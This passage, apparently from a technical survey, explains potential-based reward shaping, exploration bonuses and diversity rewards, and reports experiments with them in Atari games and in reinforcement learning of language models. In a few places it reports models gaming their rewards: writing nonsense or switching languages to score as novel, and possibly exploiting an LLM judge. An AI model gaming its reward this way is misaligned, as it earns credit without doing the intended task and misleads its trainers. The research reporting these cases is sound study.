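Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. After N steps, the total is γᴺ times the last potential, minus the first. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so as long as the potentials are bounded, the total approaches −Φ₀. This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. This property is called policy invariance. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

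A potential can still change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent trained with these rewards makes the same updates as an agent that starts with the potential added to its value estimates and trains without them. The potential therefore works like a first guess about which states are good, and the agent can revise that guess through experience.

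A guessed potential can also fail to help. In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the valley's lowest point as a potential. The agent still learned to reach the flag, but no sooner than without the added term. They suggest this was because the agent lost reward each time the car rolled back down, which it has to do to build up speed.

### Taking the bonus back

The cancellation is incomplete when an episode ends after N steps, because γᴺ times the last potential remains and the agent can influence where it finishes. If one exit has a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and another has no task reward and a potential of 5, the agent may prefer the second, even though only the first earns task reward. The standard correction, from 2017, is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

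Exploration bonuses raise another difficulty, because they depend on what the agent has seen before and not just on its current state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way round it. Let F be the bonus at one step, U the discounted total of all bonuses from that step to the end of the episode, and U′ the same total from the next step. Then

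F = U − γU′

If the potential is −U, this is already a difference of potentials. Nobody has to know U in advance, because the agent only receives F. The program gives the agent the usual bonus until the last step, then subtracts the total, enlarged to make up for discounting.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and let the agent receive a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode. On the last step it loses 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, that loss is 0.81 × 2.35 ≈ 1.9, which cancels the bonuses' discounted value of 1 + 0.9. The proof applies only to bonuses that do not depend on the agent's later actions. These include prediction-error bonuses and random network distillation, but not empowerment.

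An agent that had fully learned that the loss at the end of an episode cancels the earlier bonuses would have no reason to collect them. The method relies on the agent being slow to learn this and exploring in the meantime. However, the loss can also teach the agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, when these are often the places it most needs to explore. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the final correction is zero on average.

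Forbes and colleagues tested both versions on DoorKey, the grid world with a key, a door and a goal. The bonus was a weight, either small or large, divided by the number of visits to a position in the current episode. They used a discount factor of 0.99 with the small weight and 0.995 with the large one.

| Agent | Small weight (0.005): training steps needed | Small weight: final episode length | Large weight (0.025): training steps needed | Large weight: final episode length |
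|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus taken back, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Bonus taken back, average not subtracted | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |

With the large weight, the agent with the ordinary bonus ended up taking about 11 more steps per episode than the agent whose bonus the program took back, as one would expect if the bonus made detours worthwhile. However, each row appears to come from a single training run, so some of the differences could be luck.

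### Long episodes

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored a point. The correction for discounting grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of 2.7 at the end of a 100-step episode and about 22,900 at the end of a 1,000-step episode. Cancelling each bonus after a short delay avoided this growth, but these agents still scored less than agents with an ordinary random network distillation bonus.

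A new method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when it would alter which actions the agent prefers. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. Suppose an action is expected to earn 2 less in task reward than the policy's average, but 5 more in bonuses. The action would look better than average by 3, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 3. If the action were expected to earn 6 less in task reward, the bonus could not reverse the preference, and ADOPS would leave it unchanged. When an action is at least as good as average for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus if the combined total would otherwise make the action look worse than average.

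Unlike the earlier method, ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. This matters most when the agent has not found any task reward. If all its estimates of task reward are equal, ADOPS never lowers a bonus, so the agent can follow the bonus freely.

The best version phased in the correction gradually, because the estimates are unreliable early in training. Over 20 runs, it ended with a higher average score than the ordinary bonus. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur about 4% of the time. Applying the full correction from the start also gave a higher average score than the ordinary bonus, but Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage only for the phased version.

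This evidence comes from one game. The protection also depends on the accuracy of the estimates. An agent that has never found a distant reward will estimate it at zero, and may treat the path to it as a detour.

### Information outlasts the episode

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode. The agent keeps what it has learned, so a potential that measures information should not drop to zero then. They instead define the potential on everything the agent has experienced since training began.

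They first apply this to meta-learning, in which a program trains on many tasks to find a good way of learning new ones. They prove that an added term is guaranteed to leave the best ways of learning unchanged if and only if it is a difference of potentials of this kind.

They tested the idea on pairs of levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. Each learner had ten pulls and did not know which lever was which. The potential was the number of times the learner had pulled whichever lever paid out first. This favours sticking with an early winner, which is usually the better lever. With the potential, meta-learning found good strategies sooner and still arrived at the best one. When the researchers gave the same count directly as a reward, the learners stuck with the first lever to pay out even when it was the worse one, which happens one time in ten if a learner pulls at random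 until a lever pays out.

Another theorem covers ordinary training, where the designer cares about the final policy. It requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, such as the number of different levers the agent has tried. Over an episode of N steps, the added rewards come to

γᴺ × potential at the end − potential at the start

The potential at the start of an episode is the same whichever policy the agent then uses, so the added term can favour a policy only by as much as that policy raises the potential.

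A potential between 0 and 100 can rise by 1 or more in at most 100 episodes, and by 0.1 or more in at most 1,000. After the last episode that raises it by at least 0.1, any policy that is best for the augmented reward is also within 0.1 of the best for the task. The theorem does not limit how late that episode can come, since an agent may find something new very late in training.

The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If γ = 0.99, a potential that has settled at 100 adds a reward of 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 on every step. An agent that could end the episode early would avoid some of these penalties, and might do so even if it then did worse on the task. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues therefore add all the shaping reward that the missing steps would have contributed.

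### Curiosity without the television

Prediction error cannot be used directly as a potential that never falls, because the error rises when the agent watches a noisy television and drops when the agent looks away. Lidayan and colleagues split the error into two parts. The first is a potential for the current state, equal to a fixed model's error in predicting that state's features. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions.

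They tested this on their row of eight states, with the television in the second and third. The fixed model had an error of 0 in the starting state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four. With γ = 0.95, each step of watching television earns 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 from this part of the reward, while moving from the fourth state to the fifth earns 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85. Watching television can't keep earning the accuracy part either, because random channel changes don't make the model more accurate.

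Over 20 runs, the agent learned to reach the task reward sooner than an agent with no added term, and it did not get stuck at the television. Each part also worked alone. But the researchers had written the fixed model by hand, with its largest errors in the half of the row that contained the reward. In a larger world, they would have to update the fixed model and the set of transitions periodically. Each update creates new incentives, so updates must be rare enough for the potential to settle between them.

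### A policy for exploring and a policy for the task

A designer can also keep the bonus from fading but leave it out of the reward for the policy that does the task. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues argue in *Never Give Up* (2020) that a fading bonus is a poor guide even for exploration. Once a place is no longer new, the agent has no incentive to return, even though it may not have explored what lies beyond, such as the rooms off a corridor.

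This bonus starts afresh in each episode, when the agent's memory is emptied. The agent stores a summary of every observation in that memory and receives about 1/√n, where n is an estimate of how many similar observations are already there. At this stage, a place the agent has visited in a thousand earlier episodes earns as much as a new one. The program then multiplies the amount by a number between 1 and 5, which is larger for observations that are less familiar over the whole of training, as measured by random network distillation. As observations become familiar, the multiplier falls to 1, so the bonus never disappears.

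A single policy trained with this bonus would always partly pursue it. The agent therefore learns 32 policies in one neural network, which takes the bonus weight, from 0 to 0.3, as an input. Setting the weight to zero gives a policy for the task alone. That policy can use what the network has learned about the game from exploring, even before the agent finds any task reward.

Because the bonus never fades, what counts as a new observation matters a great deal. One experiment used mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step, so that no screen was likely to appear twice. One agent used features trained to identify its own actions, and these features ignored the colours. It explored branch by branch and backtracked from dead ends. Agents with untrained features, or with random network distillation alone, learned to avoid the walls but not to explore, since they could see something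 new by moving back and forth.

In 2020, the full agent became the first to get a positive score on the Atari game Pitfall! without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. It passed through 14 rooms on average before it received any reward. The table shows scores, averaged over three runs, for the full agent, a similar agent without a bonus, and a version with only one policy, trained on the task reward and the bonus together.

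| Game | No bonus | One policy with the bonus | 32 policies, tested with a weight of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Pong | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

Pong shows the benefit of separate policies most clearly. The single policy lost badly, while the zero-weight policy played almost as well as the agent without a bonus. But on Breakout and Beam Rider, the zero-weight policy scored well below both other agents. The zero-weight policy does not pursue the bonus itself, but it shares a network with policies trained to do so, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that this sharing makes the policies interfere with each other.

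On Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy outscored the zero-weight policy. High scores in that game depend on long sequences of moves that are rewarded only much later, and the zero-weight policy had trouble learning them from the score alone.

### Adjusting the weight

EIPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a second policy to measure how much task reward the bonus is costing. One policy trains on the task reward alone. The other trains on

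(1 + λ) × task reward + exploration bonus

Ideally, this mixed policy would collect as much bonus as possible while earning as much task reward as the best policy for the task. Nobody knows how much that is, so the program compares the mixed policy with the one trained only on the task. λ rises, making the bonus count for less, when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the other, and falls when it earns more.

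In their maze with distracting objects along the bottom corridor, λ fell for about the first half million steps, before the agent had found much task reward. It levelled off when the agent began finding the reward. Its later rise shifted the agent from exploring to collecting reward.

On 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated that a run with EIPO had a 0.65 chance of outscoring a run trained on the task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for a run with an ordinary bonus from random network distillation. On a smaller set of games, they tried several fixed weights for the ordinary bonus, and none improved scores consistently. EIPO's gains were less consistent when it used a bonus for prediction errors.

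EIPO does not guarantee policy invariance. If neither policy has found a better way to do the task, comparing them can't reveal that one exists.

The simplest alternative is to reduce the bonus weight to zero on a fixed schedule, so the agent finishes training on the task reward alone, whatever the bonus was. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a linear schedule did better than a constant weight, but EIPO outscored it with a probability of 0.59. One reason may be that the right time to explore differs between games. On Carnival, EIPO raised the bonus weight near the end of training, which a decreasing schedule cannot do, and the score jumped.

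Forbes and colleagues saw a worse failure on Montezuma's Revenge. They lowered the bonus's weight steadily so that it reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. In the second half, the agent was training on the right objective, but it apparently still needed the bonus to keep reaching the rewards.

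### Why policy invariance does not suit a diversity reward

Policy invariance is useful for an exploration bonus because the designer doesn't want the bonus to affect the final policy, whereas a diversity reward is supposed to affect it. If a diversity reward cancels out, a policy that never varies receives the same total diversity reward as one that does. At the machine with levers that pay 0.5 and 0.6 coins on average, always pulling the better lever would remain the only optimal policy.

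Equally good policies are a partial exception. If two routes have exactly the same return, a robot can use both under policy invariance but gains nothing by doing so. The designer can get variety by relaxing the requirement slightly and using the diversity reward to choose among the policies with the highest task return. EIPO's ideal constraint would do this if a diversity reward replaced the exploration bonus. The robot would then gain by using both routes and lose no task reward. This works only for exact ties. If the returns were 1 and 0.99, the robot would have to take the better route every time.

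### A floor on task performance

A designer who wants more variety than policies tied for the best task reward can provide has to accept some loss of that reward, but can limit the loss. DOMiNO does this by requiring every policy in its set to earn at least a chosen share of the best task reward.

At the lever machine, a floor of 95% is 0.57 coins per pull, which lets the agent pull the worse lever up to 30% of the time. A floor of 90% is 0.54 coins per pull, which lets the agent choose between the levers with equal probability, since doing so earns an average of 0.55.

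These figures would stay the same if every task reward were ten times larger, whereas the effect of a fixed entropy weight would change. A floor therefore lets the designer decide directly how much task reward to give up.

A threshold set as a percentage of the best return does not work when returns are negative. If the best policy scores −100, 90% of that is −90, which no policy can reach. The designer can instead set the permitted loss in units of reward, for instance by accepting any policy that scores above −110.

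A floor on average reward does not prevent very low scores in single episodes. A policy that scores 100 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time meets a 90% floor. That may be acceptable in a game, but a robot that falls over once in ten attempts probably needs a separate limit on falls. The program also has to estimate the best task reward during training. If the estimate is too low, the floor will be too low, and the agent may learn varied but mediocre policies.

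### Worlds that change

Most of the methods above assume that the task stays the same. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, agree that an agent that can already solve a fixed environment has nothing more to learn from it. But they argue that a system used in the real world must keep exploring or go out of date. They give the example of a virtual assistant trained once on a fixed collection of conversations, whose answers would become less useful as events, products and everyday language changed.

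An agent at the lever machine would have the same problem if the odds could change. If the worse lever became the better one after a million pulls, an agent using UCB1 would be slow to try it again, and one new pull would barely change an average based on about 2,500 earlier pulls. A potential that counts the levers tried would not help, because it cannot rise again after the agent has tried them all.

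The remedy is to make the agent less certain of what it learned long ago. Suppose an agent knows that a lever has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting new odds on each turn. If it last checked the lever 100 turns ago, there is a 9.5% chance that the odds have changed. After 700 turns, the chance is about 50%. An information-gain bonus based on these beliefs would grow while the agent stayed away from the lever and shrink when it checked again.

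Such a bonus may continue forever, but it is still an exploration bonus, because an agent that always knew the current odds would receive no bonus. Checking is worthwhile only if the new odds last long enough for the agent to use them. If they changed on every pull, the result of one pull would not help predict the next.

Jiang and colleagues argue that exploration should go beyond any single environment, because reinforcement learning agents mostly explore fixed simulations and even a perfect explorer cannot find what a simulation leaves out. They propose a continuing search for new data and tasks, ideally at the edge of what the system can already do, with ordinary training on each new batch. They argue for this approach rather than demonstrating it experimentally. An exploration bonus could fade during each round of this process, as long as it came back when the next round brought something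 unfamiliar.

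## Exploration and diversity in training language models

Designers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model on any problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known solution. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. In a common algorithm called GRPO, it writes a group of answers to each question, often eight, and the checker gives each a task reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then receives a score:

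(its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If two answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

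### How answers narrow

As a model improves, its answers become less varied. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that is usually right has to concentrate on right answers. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on the entropy of a model's solutions to one question. If the model is right with probability C, and there are K right solutions and M wrong ones, the entropy is at most

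h(C) + C log₂ K + (1 − C) log₂ M

where h(C) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability C. Suppose there are 100 possible solutions and only one is right. Raising C from 10% to 90% lowers the limit from 6.4 bits to 1.1. If ten of the 100 are right, it falls only from 6.6 bits to 4.1.

Models' outputs can also become less varied than accuracy requires. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports this for models that learned board games by imitating good moves, without reinforcement learning. Showing the models several equally good moves for each position, instead of one, partly prevented this.

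Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, conclude that when a model concentrates on known answers to questions it has solved, it also starts to repeat itself on questions it has not solved. They compared the answers a model gave during training with an equal number from the original model. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but eventually solved fewer than the original model did. It also gave fewer different answers to the questions it had not solved. A question with only wrong answers provides no reward signal, so if the model had learned each question separately, its answers to unsolved questions would have stayed as varied as before.

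### Why several attempts are useful

Losing variety matters most when someone can check k answers and needs only one to be right, which is what pass@k measures.

Suppose one model always solves half of a set of questions and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. Another model has a 20% chance of solving each question on every attempt, so its pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The first model is better for a user who reads one answer, and the second for a user who can run eight answers through a proof checker.

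The usual task reward scores answers one at a time, so it favours the first model. The user with the proof checker needs variety after training ends, so pass@k is a reason for a diversity reward rather than an exploration bonus. Song and colleagues cite several studies that show this conflict in practice. The trained models had a lower pass@k than the original models when k was large, such as 512.

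### Historical and batch exploration

Song and colleagues treat the two purposes separately. Their "historical exploration" encourages a model to try answers it has rarely given during training, so that it finds more correct ones. Their "batch exploration" encourages different answers within the current group, so that the trained model still gives varied answers.

Both methods compare only final answers. Two pieces of reasoning almost never match word for word, but the original models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many attempts. Counting final answers also has a theoretical advantage, but only if what the model learns from one line of reasoning carries over to others that reach the same answer. Song and colleagues prove that without this carry-over, the reward lost to exploration can grow with the number of lines of reasoning, even if there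 are few final answers.

The historical bonus is a version of UCB's count-based bonus, with each answer to a question treated as a lever:

historical bonus = the smaller of 1 and 1/√N

Here N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The batch term is a penalty:

batch term = −(number of other answers in the group that match) / (size of the group)

In a group of eight, each copy of an answer that appears three times receives −2/8, or −0.25, while an answer that appears once receives zero. The penalty does not depend on earlier groups, so it would still apply to a model with nothing left to learn. Song and colleagues added each term to the answers' scores with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

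### One try settles the question

The historical bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to a difference between mathematics questions and slot machines. A slot machine's payout varies from pull to pull, but the checker always returns the same result for the same answer, so one try is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

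The bonus is still 0.5 when N reaches 4, although the model could learn nothing more about whether that answer is right. A bonus based strictly on uncertainty about the answer would drop to zero after the first try. The bonus can be useful anyway, because practice on one question affects how the model reasons about others. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating known wrong answers harms performance on new questions.

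To solve this, they subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the resulting term is positive when N is below 4 and negative when N is above 4. On the easier of their two datasets they subtracted 1, so the term could only penalise repetition. They switched the term off when every answer in a group was right, to avoid penalising the model for repeating correct answers.

### Results on mathematics questions

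Song and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. The easier training dataset was MATH, with 7,500 questions, and the harder one was a set of 3,840 questions from DAPO. They tested the models on four other sets of competition-style questions. The table gives average scores over three runs at the end of training, using the historical bonus with the constant subtracted.

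| Model and training data | Measure | No added term | Historical | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | pass@1 | 21.5% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| | pass@32 | 39.5% | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama, DAPO | pass@1 | 19.6% | 24.2% | 22.7% |
| | pass@32 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, MATH | pass@1 | 38.1% | 39.1% | 38.2% |
| | pass@32 | 59.3% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, DAPO | pass@1 | 39.9% | 41.9% | 41.2% |
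| | pass@32 | 58.0% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

The historical bonus gave the best pass@1 in three of the four cases, and the batch penalty gave the best pass@32 in all four. These results are consistent with the bonus mainly helping a model find right answers and the penalty mainly preserving variety. However, some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

Much of the benefit at pass@32 came from pass@32 falling less over a long training run. For Llama on DAPO, it fell from a peak of 47.4% to 36.2% at the end of training without an added term, and from 46.9% to 41.0% with the batch penalty.

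Song and colleagues also counted how many different final answers appeared in each group of eight. On unsolved questions, the average was 4.81 with no added term, 4.86 with the historical bonus and 5.39 with the batch penalty. On solved questions, all three averages were about 2.3, so the batch penalty added variety mainly where the model had not yet found a right answer.

In a separate test, they trained Llama on 996 questions that the original model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Both methods helped it solve more of these questions, and the gain was larger than on the other datasets. But training on these questions did not meaningfully improve its performance on the test questions, with or without an added term.

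### How each method can fail at the other's purpose

A model can collect the historical bonus without giving varied answers. In each round, it could repeat the answer it has given least often eight times. Over many rounds it would try everything, but a user who asked for eight answers would get eight copies of the same one.

The batch penalty can fail in the opposite way. A model could give the same set of eight different wrong answers in every round. It would never be penalized, because no two answers in a group match, but after the first round it would learn nothing new about which answer is right.

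Song and colleagues argue that in practice the two methods help each other. Trying more answers over time gives a model more to choose from within each group, and varying its answers within each group makes it less likely to settle too early. The evidence for this claim is uneven. The historical bonus raised final pass@32 in three of the four cases, but it barely changed the number of different answers per group. The published comparisons test the methods separately, so they don't show how much a model would gain from using both.

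### Novelty within the current group

Counting final answers works only when the program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is harder for essays or computer programs. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead compare the model's internal activity while it processes each answer. They average this activity over the whole answer and compress it into a list of 512 numbers, h. The bonus is

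hᵀ(λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹h

where the sum covers the answers used for comparison, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few of the other lists share. If three answers in a group have identical lists and the other five point in unrelated directions, each of the three receives about 1/3 and each of the five about 1.

The formula comes from exploration theory, where the sum covers everything the agent has seen and the bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data. During training, however, Tuyls and colleagues restart the sum for each group. An answer can therefore earn the full bonus even if the model gave a nearly identical one in the previous round. This change makes the exploration bonus work as a diversity reward, much like the batch penalty of Song and colleagues.

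On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as one trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. Training usually lowers pass@k below the original model's when k is large, but the bonus prevented this.

Tuyls and colleagues also used the formula without any training, to choose which answers from a large pool to send to a checker. Here the sum covers every answer already chosen, so near-copies of those answers score lower. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this made checking more than 50% more efficient on four of the five tasks. The smallest models gained nothing or did worse, possibly because their internal activity reflects an answer's meaning less accurately. The method also did not help when the model sampled its words very randomly, perhaps because incoherent text looked novel.

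The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar problem with easy-to-compute measures of novelty, since a model can raise its score by writing nonsense. It also notes that most methods keep the weight of the added term fixed throughout training. A term that doesn't shrink on its own therefore keeps its full influence to the end.

### Rewarding variety among good answers

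One way to discourage nonsense is to reward variety only in answers that are also good. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called Darling, which uses the reward

quality × share of the other answers in the group that differ in meaning

A separate network, trained on pairs of texts, classifies whether two answers mean the same thing. If two of four jokes rely on the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the three others, so its reward is its quality score multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full reward.

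Darling gives a wrong answer to a mathematics question a quality of zero, so the answer receives no reward, however unusual it is. The added variety is therefore not meant to help the model test doubtful ideas. GX-Chen and colleagues object that multiplying by diversity can rank a worse policy above a better one. Their objection concerns a policy's average score, but Darling scores each answer separately, so a wrong answer never scores above its group's average.

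Li and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of competition questions. Compared with GRPO, Darling raised pass@1 by 3.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger, and pass@128 by 7.6 points for the smaller and 10.2 for the larger. The larger gains at pass@128 suggest that the models gave more varied solutions, and the gains at pass@1 show that this variety did not reduce accuracy.

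They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user requests, using another model's ratings as the measure of quality. On a test of variety, the original model averaged 5.28 distinct answers per request. GRPO reduced this to 2.08, while Darling raised it to 5.49 and also did better on tests of quality. In one example, a user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet. The original 70-billion-parameter version of Llama recommended Amazon all four times. After training with Darling, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

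The effect of a diversity reward depends on how it measures difference. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the four-billion-parameter model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

### An incentive that does not fade with success

Darling gives no credit for a wrong answer that tries a promising new approach. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, wanted models to keep trying such approaches, so they reward sets of answers:

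set reward = average task reward × (number of different strategies / number of answers)

A language model sorts the answers by strategy. Each answer receives credit based on the scores of the sets that contain it, so a wrong answer can gain credit if it adds a new strategy to a set that also contains right answers.

Orney and colleagues compare this with simply adding a diversity bonus to the task reward. If the model is right with probability p and the bonus has weight λ, training encourages a wrong answer only when

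its diversity score ≥ p/λ + average diversity score

The diversity score is at most 1, so with λ = 0.5, no wrong answer can meet this condition once the model is right more than half the time. Orney and colleagues see this as a weakness, and see an advantage in their own method because its incentive does not vanish as the success rate rises.

The set reward depends only on the current answers, so a strategy that has failed a thousand times counts as much as one the model has never tried. This is desirable in a diversity reward, but not in an exploration bonus. Suppose sets contain four answers and only one strategy works, but it always works. Four right answers have a set reward of 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while three right answers and one wrong attempt using another strategy have a higher one, 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375.

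If the only alternative is one strategy that never works, a model that uses the good strategy with probability p has an average set reward of

0.5p − 0.25p⁴

This is largest when p is about 0.79. Even a model with complete information about the problem would therefore do best by giving a wrong answer about a fifth of the time. If several strategies work, the model can vary its answers among them without giving wrong ones.

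The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and several sets of competition questions. Poly-EPO raised pass@k by up to 20% on mathematics tests. The original model overtook both ordinary GRPO and GRPO with an added diversity bonus by k = 32. Poly-EPO also did at least as well as the others when the model's most common answer over many attempts counted as its final answer.

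During training, the number of strategies among correct answers fell under ordinary GRPO, stayed level under GRPO with the added bonus, and rose under Poly-EPO. The language model judge that sorted answers for the reward also made these counts, so the rise may partly reflect how it distinguishes strategies. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit the judge. On two artificial tasks with unlimited correct answers, such as finding numbers that satisfy an equation, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

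How much a model needs extra variety also depends on its earlier training. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a fixed number of attempts at hard mathematics questions, and compared independent attempts with a method that chose six different openings and spent the remaining attempts refining them. Refinement mostly helped or made no difference for models with instruction or reinforcement training, whose answers were already narrow. It did not help the base models, whose answers were more varied, and it made some of them worse, perhaps because they still had many other approaches to try.

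Choraria and colleagues classify uncertainty about which approaches can solve a problem as aleatoric because it does not depend on the model. But trying the approaches would reduce that uncertainty, which makes it epistemic in the usual sense.

### Agents that act over many steps

Song and colleagues tested only single answers, and expected exploration to matter more when a model has to act repeatedly. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied two such tasks in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household chores by typing commands, and in WebShop it looks for products in a simulated online shop. Agents often got stuck, for example by repeating a command that had already failed.

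Dupty and colleagues penalise the agent each time it receives an observation it has already seen in the same episode. The penalty is 1/40 of the reward for success, so 30 repeats cancel three quarters of that reward. New observations bring no reward, so the agent cannot gain by delaying the end of a task to see more, as it might if novelty were rewarded.

The record of past observations resets at the start of every episode, so the penalty doesn't fade as the agent learns. But it may have little effect on an agent that knows the task well, because a direct route usually repeats few observations. When the agents failed, they tended to keep looking for new observations until they ran out of steps.

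With the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. The published results for GiGPO, another way of training such agents, were 86.7% and 65.0%. In ALFWorld, 11.5% of the model's steps were repetitive, compared with 45.3% for GiGPO. In WebShop, the shares were 40.8% and 43.3%, so less repetition probably does not explain most of the gain there.

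A more controlled test on ALFWorld compared two agents that differed only in whether they had the penalty. After 100 training steps, in rooms the agents had not seen, repeated observations made up 61.8% of steps without the penalty and 36.6% with it. Agents found the object they needed in 64.8% of episodes without the penalty and 85.9% with it. Dupty and colleagues caution that larger models may get stuck less often even without the penalty.

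An agent can see something new without learning how its environment works. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that many bonuses described as curiosity for language models measure only how varied the model's own output is. A model can be unsure what to write for reasons unrelated to what it knows about its environment. The researchers would reserve "curiosity" for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions through experience, choose actions for what they will reveal, and retain what they learn.

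They propose behavioural tests for each requirement. In one, an agent chooses between actions of similar value for the task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and should lose that preference when the designer removes the added term. In another, an agent that makes a set of observations should improve its predictions more than an agent that does not make them. These tests could distinguish an agent that seeks information from one that only varies its actions.

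Calculating a suitable bonus is harder. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that a language model's predictions can support an information-gain bonus in a restricted setting, where actions determine what the agent observes but do not change the environment. This setting excludes most agents that write code or use websites, because their actions change the environment.

Exploration bonuses fit more easily where the uncertainty is a matter of estimating averages. *Ballad* (2026) describes a program that searches for better algorithms by repeatedly asking one of several language models for a proposal. It does not know in advance which model will give the best results, and the quality of proposals varies, so one try settles little. The program adds this bonus to each model's score when choosing which to ask:

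β√(log T / n)

Here n is the number of requests the program has sent to that model, and T is the total number of requests it can make. Because T is fixed, a model's bonus stays constant while the program isn't using it, whereas in UCB1 it would grow. If the program can make 1,000 requests, the bonus after ten requests is about 1.7 times what it would be if T were the number of requests so far. The program therefore explores more at the start, when it has the most requests left to use what it learns.
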